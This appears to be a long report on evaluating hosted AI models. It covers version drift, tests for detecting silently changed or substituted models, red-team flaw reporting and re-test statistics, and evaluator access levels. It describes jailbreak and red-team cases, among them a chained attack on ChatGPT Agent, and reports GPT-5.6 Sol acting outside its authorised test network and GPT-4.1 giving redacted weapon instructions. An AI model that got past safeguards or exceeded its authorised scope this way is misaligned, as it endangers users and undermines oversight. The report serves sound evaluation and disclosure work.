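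An audit from September 2025 that was valid for a year would have expired more than three months after three of the four models were withdrawn.

### Ten of fifteen models gone

A hosted model can be withdrawn within days of being evaluated. Sarkar finished measuring on 11 June 2026 and on 17 August queried the same commercial host again for all fifteen models named in the study. Ten were no longer available. This was not a temporary fault, because the host's error messages gave retirement dates of 16 June for three models and 15 July for the other seven.

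The check covered a single host, which specialises in open models, so the proportion is weak evidence about other providers. Someone with enough hardware could still run a withdrawn model such as Google's gemma3:12b from its published weights, although the serving software and settings might differ from those of the original test. Sarkar's analyses can still be checked because Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs. Sarkar estimates that nobody could have tested half of the paper's claims from the summary tables alone.

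Once a provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it. Sarkar cites the case of Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich, who could not resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. The two researchers could not generate the answers again, although their data and code were still open to inspection.

### Faults and changes that nobody announced

Version drift can also be accidental. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem about infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks. It also cites the postmortem as a source on routing errors, which can send requests to wrongly configured servers.

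Such a fault is hard to notice from outside, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model normally scores 70 per cent, and the fault affects 16 per cent of requests and halves the model's score on them. The overall score falls by 5.6 points, to 64.4 per cent. If scores on an agent test vary between runs with a standard deviation of more than 5 points, a tester would probably put this drop down to chance. A tester who logged the time of every call can at least identify the affected runs once the provider publishes the dates of the fault.

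xAI's chatbot Grok had a different problem in 2025. On three occasions, the version on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. A test of Grok on one of those days would have measured instructions that the company says it did not intend.

Two cases from 2026 are less certain, because no provider has confirmed them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The experiment's main measure, coupling, averaged 1.176 in eight runs in May and was exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. A silent model update could explain the change, but so could a fault in the test software or in the serving of the model that month, so the paper goes too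 far in calling an update "the only plausible explanation". Repeating the run eight times would not reveal a fault that affected every run.

Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The name did not identify a fixed version, so product drift is a likely explanation.

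### How outsiders test an endpoint

A tester can check whether an endpoint has changed without help from the provider, by comparing samples of its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic method, here for a host that claims to serve a model with published weights:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, such as the openings of encyclopedia paragraphs that the model has to continue.
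2. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect about ten answers per prompt, with the temperature at 1.
3. Collect the same number of answers from the endpoint with the same settings.
4. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character. Average these counts for pairs within the trusted sample, pairs within the endpoint's sample, and pairs with one answer from each.
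5. Add the two averages from within the samples and subtract twice the average between them.
6. Shuffle the answers between the two samples at random, recalculate, and repeat this many times. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

In a hypothetical example, two answers from the same source match at 120 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 120, the result is 120 + 120 − (2 × 120) = 0, which gives no sign of a difference. If they match at only 100, the result is 120 + 120 − (2 × 100) = 40. The shuffling shows whether 40 is more than chance would produce. To look for change over time, the tester replaces the trusted sample with earlier answers from the same endpoint. This also works for closed models.

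In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights, and counted only these as failing, to allow for common practice. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, although the researchers state that no provider saw the results before publication.

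A failed test is a reason to run the full evaluation again, not proof of fraud or even of lower quality. The host may have stored the weights at lower precision, added a hidden watermark to the text or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

**Tracking log-probabilities.** Repeating the two-sample test every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several. If the average for one token was −1.20 last week and is −1.35 now, the difference is 0.15. The method averages these differences over all the tokens and uses shuffling, as above, to judge whether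 the result is larger than chance would produce. A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all its weights and so slightly affect almost every output.

For more than four months, the researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour. At that frequency, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. They therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, for which users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Hosts of open models ran about four-fifths of the endpoints, but their rate of suspected changes was still higher after adjusting for the time tracked, at about 1.1 per endpoint a year, compared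 with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

None of the 37 changes has been confirmed. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a different tokenizer setting.

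This method fails where the provider withholds log-probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it from the old model. A change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner, may not change the first token.

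The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a way to detect changes in a hosted model using only the text of its answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At temperature 0, the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the endpoints tested. The tester then repeats the chosen prompts at intervals and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The method depends on endpoints being slightly unpredictable at temperature 0, so it would presumably find few usable prompts on a fully deterministic one.

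**Partial substitution.** A dishonest host can replace the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. The risk is greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow" services that claim to pass requests to official models such as GPT-5, and found evidence consistent with some of their endpoints misreporting which model they used. A researcher who used such a service might publish results under the name of a model that didn't produce them.

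*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for dilution. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how unlikely each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, but these choices shift all the answers together. The test therefore adjusts for a shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. It needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

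The test's results depend heavily on which model is substituted. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by another model, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, the chance was zero, even with 400 requests. When a different host served the same older release, the test detected it 69 per cent of the time. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of the partial substitutions in the company's main comparison. A comparison by people who had not developed any of the competing methods would be more convincing.

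The following figures come from the developers of the four methods. In the second row, 0.5 means a method does no better than guessing, and 1 means it perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text from the endpoint and from a reference | Median of 77.4 per cent for lower precision and watermarks, but much weaker for 16-bit against 32-bit weights | Under $1 for each audit |
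| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | 0.915 on small changes, compared with 0.670 for the two-sample test | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Border prompts | Text only | Close to log-probability tracking | About a thirtieth of other text-only methods |
| API-TAIL | Text, and the weights of the claimed model | At least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of answers substituted | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU |

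The figures in different rows come from different models and different kinds of change, so only the two numbers in the second row are directly comparable. Both come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Retirement and preservation policies

A statistical test can reveal a change only after it happens, so users also depend on advance notice from the provider. Facchini collected the public policies and contracts of six companies on 29 October 2026. The table leaves out DeepSeek, whose models Facchini used through Together AI.

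| Company | Minimum notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice or status of a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 active, with retirement no earlier than 1 September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
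| Google | None stated for stable versions | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either reason applied to gpt-4.1. These are the only two cases in which Facchini could compare a stated period with the notice given, so they don't establish how often providers give less notice than their policies state. Google, which promises no notice period for stable versions, gave slightly more notice than either company.

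None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or promises notice before it changes or is withdrawn. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation, which the company can edit at any time, but not in its commercial terms. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private. One person classified the 43 passages behind this comparison with help from a language model, though the published list of sources lets others check them.

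A company can promise to keep a model available without promising to keep it unchanged. Four of the companies offer identifiers for fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will stay the same under such an identifier, but the promise excludes its infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. These exclusions cover most of what this report calls version drift. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can change the output of the same model.

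Anthropic is the only company in Facchini's comparison with a stated commitment to preserve model weights, which it says it will keep for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a retired model back, but gives outsiders no right to use it. Weights that a developer has already released, such as DeepSeek's, are less likely to become unavailable because anyone can keep a copy.

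### Keeping old results usable

The cheapest protection is a fixed set of check questions that the evaluator runs on a schedule. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes of a request x under the old and new versions, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. D is the share of requests with different outcomes. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 requests twice on the first day to see how much the outcomes normally vary, and 12 differ. A month later, a new run differs from the original on 30. The increase of 18 is nearly three times its standard error of about 6.5, so ordinary variation is an unlikely cause.

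This measure misses changes in what the answers say. If a model still answers a question about medicines but now gives the wrong dose, the outcome is "answer" both times. The check set therefore also needs questions with known answers. Evaluators should keep the set private and stable, and record every part of the result that matters, which in Facchini's test means both the funding decision and the amount.

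Certain events should also trigger a new test, even when none is scheduled. Facchini suggests deprecation notices, announced redirects and changed system fingerprints. Testing after every fingerprint change would be impractical with an endpoint like the one in Zhu and Zhang's study, which returned 19 different fingerprints in one day. For announced updates, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that keep a company from adopting a new version until it passes the company's own tests. A gate cannot stop a silent change, because the company is already using the new version by the time it runs its tests.

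Facchini also proposes that auditors test a whole class of models instead of a single one, since the preference for elite universities appeared in every model. Such testing would support a general warning about the class, but it would not give a customer a reliable figure for any one model, because the size of the bias differed so much between them.

Every published result should include the dates of its runs as well as the model's identifier. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive. A regulator can reduce this risk by accepting an audit only with recent results from the check set, and requiring a new audit when the provider replaces the model.

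When a provider announces a retirement, evaluators should run the old model and its successor side by side before the old one is withdrawn. Facchini could do this on the same day only for OpenAI's models. For the other three pairs, the two measurements were a year apart, so the effect of the new model is mixed up with the effects of anything else that changed in that year.

After a model is retired, researchers need access to the model itself to answer new questions about it. Johnson and Obradovich argued in 2024 for ways of retiring AI systems that preserve them for research. A developer could release the weights, keep a small endpoint open to approved researchers, or run their requests for them a few times a year. Releasing the weights gives outsiders the most freedom, but it is irreversible and may expose trade secrets or dangerous abilities. The other two options avoid these problems,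 but the developer has to maintain old software and researchers have to trust it to load the right model. With any of these options, the developer would have to preserve the system prompt, filters, default settings and serving software along with the weights, since all of them can affect a score.

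## Passing on red-team findings so that others can confirm and fix them

Red-teamers attack a model or its safeguards to find out how they fail. They usually report a finding, which describes one failure and how to cause it. A score gives average performance on a fixed set of tasks, but a finding needs only one successful attack, which may follow hundreds of unsuccessful ones. Suppose a tester tries 500 different prompts once each and one of them gets a harmful answer. The finding is genuine, but nobody knows yet whether that prompt works every time or worked once by luck. The success rate of 1 in 500 doesn't settle this, because it covers all the prompts and the successful one was tried only once.

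A finding also depends heavily on the safeguards in place at the time. For example, an attack that worked on Fable 5 in June 2026 could fail in July because Anthropic had added a safety filter.

A developer usually needs a full description of the attack to fix the flaw, but the same description would help an attacker. Red-teamers have therefore adopted coordinated disclosure from software security, in which the tester reports the flaw to the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

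### What a usable report contains

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers stressed that they need to know the model's version and whether the tester used a website, an endpoint or another company's product. Most of the systems' reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit these other details or leave them to a free-text field.

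The entries in this table are invented, but they show the detail a recipient needs.

| Part of the report | Invented entry | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | larch-2-2026-06-11, developer's own endpoint, high reasoning effort | Set up the same system |
| Safeguards | Default filters on, filter version unknown, no system prompt | Find out which layer failed |
| Date | 3 September 2026, 14:10 to 16:30 UTC, with session identifiers | Find its own records of the conversations |
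| Attempts and successes | 3 of 30 with the final prompt, after about 400 other prompts | Decide how many times to try |
| Rule for success | Two reviewers agreed that the answer gave usable help with a prohibited task | Apply the same standard |
| Severity | High, because the answer went beyond what a web search returned | Decide what to fix first |
| Evidence | All 30 transcripts, encrypted | Check the tester's judgement |
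| Who else knows | One other developer, nothing public | Coordinate the fix and judge how urgent it is |
| Restrictions | Government institutes may see it, no publication before 1 December | Share it without breaking an agreement |

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The required fields identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, and give its impact and the time. Steps for reproducing the flaw and statistics on its success are optional. A tester can therefore file a valid report without stating the number of attempts, which leaves the developer to guess how long to keep trying. The short list of required fields is a compromise between reporters, who wanted a simple form, and recipients, who wanted more detail. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found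 earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Some evidence is illegal to possess or send, notably sexual images of children, including images made by AI. Only one of the 12 existing systems gives guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start, blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

### Judging severity

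Two testers may rate the same flaw very differently if each uses a private scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other models and tools.
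- Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of deployment measures how easily someone can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery measures how easily someone else could find it.

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain. A jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new scores 0 for capability gain even if it works every time. Because other tools keep improving, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026, so a rating should include its date. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

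A severity judgement can have large consequences, as it did for Fable 5. The Decoder reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June 2026, after about two weeks.

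### One finding from discovery to publication

A better-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, red-teamed the product in July 2025. The team found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker.

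Testers who report a flaw as soon as they find it, without investigating what it makes possible, can make a serious flaw look minor. CAISI's team investigated further and combined the two flaws with a weakness in the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

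CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately. Only OpenAI could repair its product, so choosing the recipient was easy, but a flaw in one company's model may also affect others. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic. Some people instead post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before the developer has a fix.

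To confirm the finding, the developer then has to choose which version of the system to test and how many attempts to make. A common mistake is to close the report after a few attempts fail to reproduce the behaviour. The developer and the reporter may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. At a red-teaming event during the hacker conference DEF CON 32, an independent panel settled such disputes. Participants received a document stating what the model was meant to do, which gave the panel a standard to apply.

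OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Failures in a model's behaviour are often harder to repair, and the developer may have to choose between a new filter, stricter account enforcement and further training. Blocking the exact wording in the report is quick but may leave close variants working. If the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies others have already downloaded.

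After the fix, someone has to repeat the attack. The developer can do this, but the original tester knows the attack better and has less reason to declare the flaw fixed. The usual mistake is to stop after the attack fails a few times. OpenAI's account does not mention CAISI re-testing this fix.

OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, without the details needed to repeat the attack. Publishing before the fix would have exposed users, but never publishing would have left other makers of AI agents unaware of a type of weakness their products might share.

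### How many clean attempts a re-test needs

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, ten attempts will all fail with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. It takes 29 attempts to bring that probability below 5 per cent, to 4.7 per cent.

| Success rate of the attack | Chance that ten attempts are all clean | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
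|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Twenty-nine failed attempts in a row are good evidence that the attack's success rate has fallen below 10 per cent, but the attack may still work sometimes. If the fix cut the rate from 10 to 1 per cent, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that all 29 attempts in a re-test would fail. An attacker who could try 300 times would still have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

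The original success rate is also uncertain. In the invented report, the attack worked in 3 of 30 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 per cent. A cautious re-tester would plan for the low end, which requires 149 clean attempts.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose a developer has installed a fix on nine of ten servers, and the attack always works on the tenth. If each attempt goes to a random server, 29 attempts will reveal the problem about 95 per cent of the time. If all 29 go to the same server because they belong to one session, they will miss it 90 per cent of the time. Attempts that repeat one prompt at temperature 0 may not be independent either, since they can be near-copies. The provider may also block the tester's account after the first few attempts, so the later ones never test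 the fix. A re-tester should spread the attempts over several sessions and days, and record any that an account block stopped.

If the old version is still available, the re-tester should run the attack on it too. If the attack also fails there, the re-test may contain a mistake, and the attack's failure on the new version is not evidence that the fix works. The re-tester should also try variants of the original wording and count their results separately.

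The same arithmetic applies to broader searches. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two of the models. For each of these, the 1,000 random attacks imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than about 0.3 per cent of such attacks would work. This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from FAR.AI's collection of published techniques. On the other two models, the random attacks produced 18 and 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 231 and 385. A skilled attacker may therefore succeed even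 when a random search finds nothing.

### Safeguard testing with government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked with OpenAI over many rounds to attack, repair and re-test safeguards. From May to August 2025, it looked for universal jailbreaks for the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

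UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect harmful content. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably detect and eventually ban an ordinary user who set off that many.

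The institute's access makes the findings harder to interpret, because testers who can read a monitor's reasoning will find weaknesses that an outsider might never discover. OpenAI's account gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so readers can't judge how much the safeguards improved.

In 2026, OpenAI published UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had twice acted outside the simulated network it was authorised to attack. OpenAI also reported that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the open internet, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Without that detail, readers might have assumed the model had ignored a clear instruction.

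### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could complete the tests. The results are therefore about the models themselves and may not apply to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

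In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. They judged that o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. But they had built their harness for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using its tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. They think these errors did not substantially affect the results on misuse, but made the more complex tests harder to interpret.

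OpenAI (2025) initially found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well than o3 and o4-mini on one benchmark. Its staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic scorer, which had often marked an answer as harmful when the model had declined indirectly or steered the user towards something safe. In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models, so Claude may have done well partly because the attacks weren't designed for it.

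OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings, and both warned against precise comparisons between their models. OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5 and Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.1, but each relied on its own tests, and the exchange did not include a re-test by the other company. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take a lot of organising, and consider publishing the test materials easier to scale up.

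### Reaching other affected developers

A tester who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it to each of them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of required fields ranged from four on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 on a US cybersecurity agency's form. The forms also classify flaws differently, so the tester can't just copy answers from one form to another. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. FLARE-AI can send one report to several recipients of the tester's choice. By default, it does not store reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

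Developers also share findings privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the vulnerabilities can include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. About a year after the agreement, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Members must keep the information confidential and comply with competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell each other.

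The update does not report how many findings members shared or whether any led to a fix. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, which may mean that sharing is rare or confidential. A tester who reports a flaw to one member therefore can't assume that the others will hear about it. The agreement does not cover non-members, though the Forum plans a trial with other developers of advanced AI. Members also use the Forum to protect their businesses. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through it about rivals who train models on their outputs.

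Developers may also brief governments voluntarily on early red-team results. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that clearer legal protections would encourage developers to share more.

A broader proposal followed in August 2026, when an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia announced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, would let organisations report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, under independent governance. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in the article that ordinary vulnerability reporting doesn't work well for AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misuses access it should not have had. He expects reports of near misses to be especially useful because companies seldom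 publish them.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking the provider's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these terms and their enforcement deter good-faith research, because testers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. None of the seven leading developers they assessed offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

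The paper proposes two kinds of safe harbour for good-faith research. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers, and in a technical one, it also protects their accounts from suspension. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The protection would apply even if the findings embarrassed the company.

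Developers have reasons to limit such promises. A tester looking for a way to obtain weapons information sends much the same messages as someone who wants to build a weapon. If claiming to do research were enough to prevent a ban, attackers would do so too. Account bans were also part of the defence in the UK AISI tests, since finding a jailbreak set off so many warnings. A company can reduce this risk by approving testers in advance and exempting only their accounts, as OpenAI did for UK AISI. But then the company chooses who may test its models, and it may prefer people unlikely to criticise it.

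HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard set of protections for testers in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), these give testers clear authorisation from the organisations that adopt them. HackerOne's general terms for security research exclude extortion and advise researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. A company's promise covers only its own claims and does not bind public prosecutors or the owners of other systems that the test affects, so someone testing an AI agent on the open internet may need permission from several parties.

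### Who receives the dangerous details

A tester can share a finding without sending everyone the same document. FLARE-AI is designed to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. A fuller arrangement could have four levels:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Developer of the affected system | Full transcripts, steps for reproducing the failure, and session identifiers |
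| Other developers that may have the same flaw | Enough to test their own systems, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Government institute or other trusted body | Evidence of severity, and the full attack if it has to confirm the finding |
| Public | System, dates, type of failure, attempts and successes, and whether a re-test was clean |

Readers at the public level have to trust those who saw more. For instance, Bowman and colleagues published a conversation in which GPT-4.1 explained how to prepare a biological weapon, but they removed the weapon's name and all five steps. Readers can see that the model complied, but they can't tell whether its instructions would have worked. An institute with suitable specialists could read the full text and publish only its judgement.

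The tester may be able to release more once every affected developer has fixed the flaw, since the attack should no longer work. However, if the model's answer contains working instructions for a weapon, it remains dangerous after the fix, so the tester should keep it restricted even after publishing the prompt that produced it.

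## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

A developer that keeps its weights private also decides how closely outsiders can examine its models. Before the work begins, it normally agrees a contract with the evaluator that determines which claims the evaluator can check and how much of the evidence it can share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. An evaluator that sees only a model's answers can confirm far fewer claims than one that can also read the developer's records.

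### Three levels of access

"External testing" can mean a few days of sending prompts or several months inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can describe these arrangements more precisely. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

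- Access Level 1 (AL1) gives black-box access, which means that the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. It can also read the model's written reasoning, switch safety filters off, and test a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.
- AL2 adds grey-box access. The evaluator can see log-probabilities and the filters' decisions, change the sampling method, and fine-tune the model on its own data.
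- AL3 adds white-box access. The evaluator can see and change the numbers that the model computes internally, and can test the filters separately. The developer also provides full reports and transcripts of its own tests.

The paper lists what the developer provides at each level. From those lists, one can work out what the evaluator is able to check:

| Level | Claims the evaluator can check | Claims it must take on trust |
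|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model can do a certain dangerous task, or fails because of a refusal or filter | What the developer's own tests found, and what the training data contained |
| AL2 | Modest further training does not bring out a hidden ability, and the filters react as described | Whether the developer's test results follow from its logs |
| AL3 | The developer's reported results match its transcripts, and the model shows no known internal signs of deliberate failure | Whether the transcripts and data descriptions are complete |

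At all three levels, the evaluator usually accesses the model through the developer's servers, so it also has to trust that it is testing the model the developer will release. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release, even if everyone is honest.

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes less access than showing that it lacks one. Black-box access is enough if the model completes the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used poor prompts or too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the correct option in a question about weapons. An evaluator at AL1 who asks 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the correct answer. At AL2, a single request can reveal that the option has a log-probability of −6.9, or about 1 in 1,000.

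The case for AL3 is based on experiments with open models, where white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts alone missed. When the paper appeared in January 2026, its researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such access on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

An evaluator that cites one of these levels should still list what it received, because the definitions are not entirely consistent. The paper describes AL1 as providing "minimal information", but AL1 includes performance figures for safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as "substantial" information. It also describes AL2 as giving evaluators more time, although both levels specify at least 20 business days. The EU Code of Practice describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less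 than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More of one kind of access may not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with one week may not have time to read the extra documents a developer provides. An evaluator who can only send prompts will not easily find a backdoor, even with a full description of the training data.

### Contract terms

Two evaluators with the same access to a model may still produce reports of very different value, because their contracts differ on other points.

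| Term | What the parties should settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Which facts the evaluator may repeat, to whom and from what date | The evaluator cannot explain how it reached its result |
| Review before publication | Whether the developer can correct, redact or block the report, and whether the evaluator can disclose this | Readers mistake an edited report for a complete one |
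| Time | Number of working days, dates, and the right to return | The evaluator finds a gap in the data but cannot fill it |
| Interviews | Who chooses the staff, and how the evaluator can use what they say | The evaluator hears only from people the developer selected |
| Logs | Who keeps them, for how long, and who may score them again | Nobody can recompute the result later |
| Payment | Fees, free computing and other business between the parties | Readers cannot allow for the evaluator's interests |

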